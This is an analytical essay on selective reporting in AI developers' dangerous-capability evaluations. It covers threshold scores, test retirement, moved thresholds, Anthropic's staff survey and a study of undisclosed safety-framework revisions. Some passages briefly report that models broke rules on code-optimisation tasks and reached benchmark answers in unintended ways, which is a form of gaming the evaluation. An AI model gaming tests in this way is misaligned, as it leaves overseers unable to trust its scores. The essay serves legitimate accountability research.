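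Anthropic bases many of its thresholds on human performance, but the effect can be similar. It estimated that most of the thresholds in the research tasks it gave Claude Opus 4.5 represented 4 to 40 hours of human work. As models become able to do longer tasks, they pass such thresholds one after another, so at almost any time they will score just above or just below a few of them. Opus 4.5 passed the 4-hour threshold on a forecasting task but fell short of the 40-hour threshold on the compiler task.

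Progress on a single test can also bring scores close to a threshold. Anthropic has used a 50% threshold for its hard programming problems since at least Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score for Opus 4 comes from *Claude 4*, an online primer, and the others come from Anthropic's own cards.

| Model | Problems solved | Pass rate | Distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.65 of 42 | 23.0% | −27.0 points |
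| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% | −10.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% | −3.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.24 of 45 | 47.2% | −2.8 points |

The last two scores are within one standard error of the threshold, both on the side that a self-serving developer would prefer. A caliper test would count both as evidence of selective reporting. But a model that improves from 23% to 50% has to pass through scores in the 40s, and progress may have slowed because the remaining problems are the hardest. The change from 42 to 45 problems also makes the rates slightly harder to compare.

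### Retiring a test after a model passes it

If developers kept running a test as their models improved and reported the results honestly, as many scores would eventually fall just above the threshold as just below it. But they often stop using a rule-out test once a model scores above the threshold, because the test can no longer rule out the capability.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a 100-question test with a rule-out threshold of 40%, and each new model scores two points higher than the last. The developer publishes every score and retires the test after the first model crosses the threshold.

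| Model | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | Published |
| 2 | 35% | Published |
| 3 | 37% | Published |
| 4 | 39% | Published |
| 5 | 41% | Published, and the developer retires the test |
| 6 | 43% | Never tested |
| 7 | 45% | Never tested |

Within five points of the threshold, about one standard error, three published scores lie below it and one lies above. Four tests with this pattern would give 12 scores below and 4 above, and a caliper test would then give a one-sided p-value of 0.038. The developer has hidden nothing, but it did not test the last two models. Their scores would have made the split even.

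A narrower band solves the problem in this example. Within two points of the threshold, each test has one score on either side, 39% and 41%. A narrow band also works more generally, because the decision to run the test again depends only on earlier scores, so the next score is about as likely to fall just above the threshold as just below. Honest retirement therefore reduces the number of results further above the threshold, but it does not produce the sudden jump at the threshold that a caliper test is meant to detect. However, system cards contain so few results that an analyst needs a wide band, often wider than the improvement from one model to the next.

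The argument also depends on the developer publishing the score that crosses the threshold, because that one score per test distinguishes honest retirement from concealment. If the developer in the example had retired each test without publishing the 41%, the count would have been 12 against 0, with a p-value of about 0.0002.

One of Anthropic's tests fits the honest pattern. Models had to remove near-duplicate entries from a file, and the threshold was a 20% success rate. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 of 30 trials (13%), which it described as below the threshold "but close to it". Opus 4 then succeeded in 32.6% of trials, according to *Claude 4*. By the time of Opus 4.5, Anthropic no longer listed the test. An analyst who read only the Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 cards would see a score just under the threshold and then no test, which looks much worse than the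 full sequence.

Anthropic was also slow to retire the AI-research tasks that Opus 4.5 passed, whereas a company that wanted to hide the crossings would have dropped them sooner. Anthropic said the tasks were no longer useful as rule-out evidence but published the results "for completeness", and it was still reporting them for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

### Moving the threshold or changing the test

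Suppose a model scores 42% against a rule-out threshold of 40%. If the developer reruns the evaluation until the model scores 39%, it adds a score just below the threshold, which is what a caliper test can detect. Two other choices would add no score there. The developer could raise the threshold to 50%, which would put the 42% eight points below it and outside the caliper test's band. Or it could drop the evaluation, leaving a gap in its later cards that looks like ordinary retirement.

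Raising the threshold can create a new cluster of scores just below it. If a developer raises it from 40% to 50% and later models score 45%, 47% and 49%, their scores will cluster below 50% as earlier ones did below 40%. An analyst who sees only the scores and current thresholds can't tell whether the developer raised the threshold to avoid a crossing or because the old one was too cautious.

A developer can have good reason to raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, because an alert that comes far too early is not much use. Google allows this when the model's risks remain acceptable and its capabilities are still far from the critical level. But the person deciding whether the alert came too early already knows the score, and Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro did not give its alert thresholds as numbers, so outsiders could not have noticed a change.

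Anthropic's use of LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, is harder to interpret. On the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic called the benchmark saturated and no longer a valid rule-out evaluation. It reported the benchmark again for Claude Opus 4, with the same threshold of human-level performance on all four chosen tasks, and did not repeat its earlier judgment alongside the results. Opus 4 matched or beat humans on three tasks but did much worse on the fourth, which involves reading scientific figures. Opus 4.5 also beat humans on every task except that one.

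Anthropic says it uses LAB-Bench because it allows comparisons between models and comes with human baselines. That is a good reason to keep publishing the scores. A critic could reply that the company had already declared the test useless for ruling out danger, then went back to presenting it with a threshold its models had not reached. Because the threshold requires success on all four tasks, one persistent weakness can keep every new model below it. An analyst should probably leave LAB-Bench out of a count of rule-outs, but should decide this before seeing which side of the threshold the scores fall on.

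Other changes went against the company's interest. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the threshold on a set of virology questions was consistent expert-level performance in every subfield. For Opus 4, it was the experts' average score of 22.1%, an easier threshold to reach. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also passed the new threshold.

A change of scoring can matter as much as a change of threshold. Anthropic ran trials of how much its models helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and regarded an improvement of up to 2.8 times as acceptable. It first reported an improvement of about 2.1 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Deloitte, which graded the plans, then updated its rubric, and the figure fell to 1.53. Opus 4 scored 2.53 under the new rubric. If the two rubrics differed by the same proportion for Opus 4, it would have scored about 3.5 under the old one, well above the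 limit. This is only a rough estimate, because the trials had different participants. Anthropic still applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4, because it judged 2.53 too close to the limit to rule out the need for them.

Anthropic dropped two code-optimisation variants from the Opus 4.5 card because models were breaking their rules, which is weaker grounds for suspicion. Anthropic's set-up had encouraged the rule-breaking by repeatedly urging the model to look for further improvements, and the automatic grader missed some violations. Although the unreliable high scores were also the unwelcome ones, dropping the two variants did not hide the model's ability, because Anthropic kept the version of the task without those rules, on which Opus 4.5 far exceeded the threshold.

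### From benchmark thresholds to a staff survey

The most consequential change on the Opus 4.5 card was that Anthropic relied on its staff survey and on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work. It wrote that the model had "roughly reached" the company's thresholds for ruling out automated AI research by benchmark alone. Its reason for using other evidence was that the benchmarks covered short, well-defined tasks, while a junior researcher has to work for weeks, cooperate with colleagues and decide what matters, so a model could do well on the benchmarks and still be unable to do the job.

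That argument is plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the crossings that made it necessary. But the new standard was easier to meet than its unanimous result suggests. The model could have passed even if a quarter of the participants had thought it could replace a junior researcher, because the limit was half. Four or five experienced users saying so would have been a serious warning. None did, but two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats.

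METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that by the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on the survey. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model under its existing safeguards but argued that the system for making such decisions had broken down. He also thought every other company's system was worse.

While models are far below the thresholds, the developer publishes many scores that it has no reason to distort. Once models get close and it might have a reason, it bases the decision on a survey or a written judgment, which is harder to test statistically.

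### What crossing a threshold costs

Developers have a reason to keep scores below a threshold only if crossing it has consequences they want to avoid. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, crossing one of the company's rule-out thresholds did not by itself lead to stronger safeguards. The model crossed most of the thresholds in the main suite of AI-research tasks, and Anthropic kept its existing level of safeguards for the release.

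Anthropic might not have had much extra work to do even if it had decided that Opus 4.5 could automate a junior researcher's job. Its policy would have required a security standard that it already applied and a written case that any misaligned goals in the model did not pose an unacceptable risk. Anthropic had published a report making such a case for Opus 4 and was confident that it could make an equally strong one for Opus 4.5. It then promised these reports for all future frontier models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, and said it no longer expected the AI-research evaluations to be "load-bearing". After that promise, a lower score on those evaluations would have saved it little work.

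The trial with Opus 4 showed that a score below a threshold did not always bring relief either. If results on both sides of a threshold lead to similar outcomes, a developer has little to gain from moving a score across it.

The incentive was probably stronger in biology. Anthropic had not applied the next level of safeguards to Opus 4.5, and it admitted that its case for ruling out the next level of biological capability was less clear than it would have liked. The trial in which the model improved experts' scores by 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2, bore directly on that decision. However, Anthropic had described a result above 2 as an important signal and had not promised to add safeguards if one occurred. Google's framework is more definite about what follows when a model reaches an alert threshold. It requires the company to assess how close the model is to the critical level and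 prepare a response, which may be to set a higher alert threshold.

Developers have some incentive to report selectively even where policy gives them none, because crossing a danger threshold can attract bad publicity. But a clean result at thresholds with weak consequences is only slight evidence of honest reporting, because the developer had little reason to cheat. The evaluations that most influence a model's safeguards deserve separate analysis, even though there are fewer of them.

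### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

Developers often revise the safety frameworks that set capability thresholds and their consequences. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how many of these changes developers disclosed themselves, for example in a changelog or an announcement.

Zhu collected the public versions of frameworks from twelve developers and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, covering 710 commitments. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

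The eight pairs that came with an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not identify 118 of these changes (30%) at all. For another 134, they named the commitment or its general subject but did not explain how it had changed. Counting both groups as undisclosed gives a rate of 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). xAI published no account for any of its four revisions, so these rates exclude them.

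Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Under the stricter definition, which doesn't count partial mentions as disclosure, 70% of these changes were undisclosed, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment. Counting partial mentions lowers the rates to 33% and 30%, which are too close to distinguish. Developers were therefore vaguer about loosening their commitments, but the evidence that they omitted such changes altogether more often is weak.

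The changes most relevant to selective reporting are those to thresholds and to the events that trigger an evaluation. Among the 60 of these that came with an account, 60% were undisclosed by the stricter definition and 18% by the looser one. In September 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it had sharpened its capability levels, but it also removed a number from one of them. The earlier version described AI progress accelerating substantially from 2020–2024 rates and gave a doubling as an example, while the new one referred only to "historical rates". In June 2026, xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often its models could be dishonest on a benchmark with a general description of acceptable risk, and published no explanation. Both changes make it harder for an analyst to compare a score with a threshold.

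A serious limitation of the study is that its only human coder, Zhu, wrote the rules and knew the hypothesis. Language models did the first round of coding and all of the reliability checks. Two models that coded a sample of 50 items agreed well with Zhu on whether a change was material, but much less well on whether the developer had fully announced it, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% one. Grouping changes by section of the document also lowers the stricter rate to 49%. Zhu does not infer intent, and a weaker commitment in a framework does not prove that anyone moved a threshold to suit a particular model's score.

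Existing law does not require developers to list every change. California's SB 53 requires large developers that materially change their framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But Zhu points out that a company can justify a revision in general terms without identifying each commitment it altered.

### What archived versions would let a tester check

Zhu's archive stores each framework with a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change to the file. This is useful because companies sometimes replace a document without changing its version label. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most made trivial corrections, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed its framework by deleting the words "match or", so that it no longer covered models that only equalled the most capable ones.

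The archive leaves out system cards. A similar collection of cards would let a tester date each threshold and compare it with the first score published for that test. The tester could then measure every later model against both the original threshold and the current one, so raising a threshold would no longer remove a score from the count. If the developer had changed the questions or the scoring, the tester would have to treat the result as coming from a new test.

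An archive would also show the last score published for each test before the developer stopped reporting that test. If that score was above the threshold, ordinary retirement is a good explanation. If scores had been rising and the last one was just below the threshold, the tester should ask whether the developer ran the test on its next model. One such case would prove little, but the same pattern across many tests would be hard to explain by honest retirement.

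Finally, a tester could compare successive copies of the same card to find edits that the developer did not record. Anthropic lists some of its edits. In March 2026, it lowered Sonnet 4.6's best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, from 74.72% to 74.01% after finding nine more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. It also inserted the word "frontier" into a commitment about future models on the Opus 4.6 card, to match the wording on the Opus 4.5 card. Both changes are small.

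The changelog for Anthropic's compliance framework, a companion to its main safety policy, records revised risk tiers in March 2026 and revised thresholds for automated AI research in June and July. By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions of the framework from the site that hosted them, so outsiders could not check how far those thresholds had moved, or in which direction.
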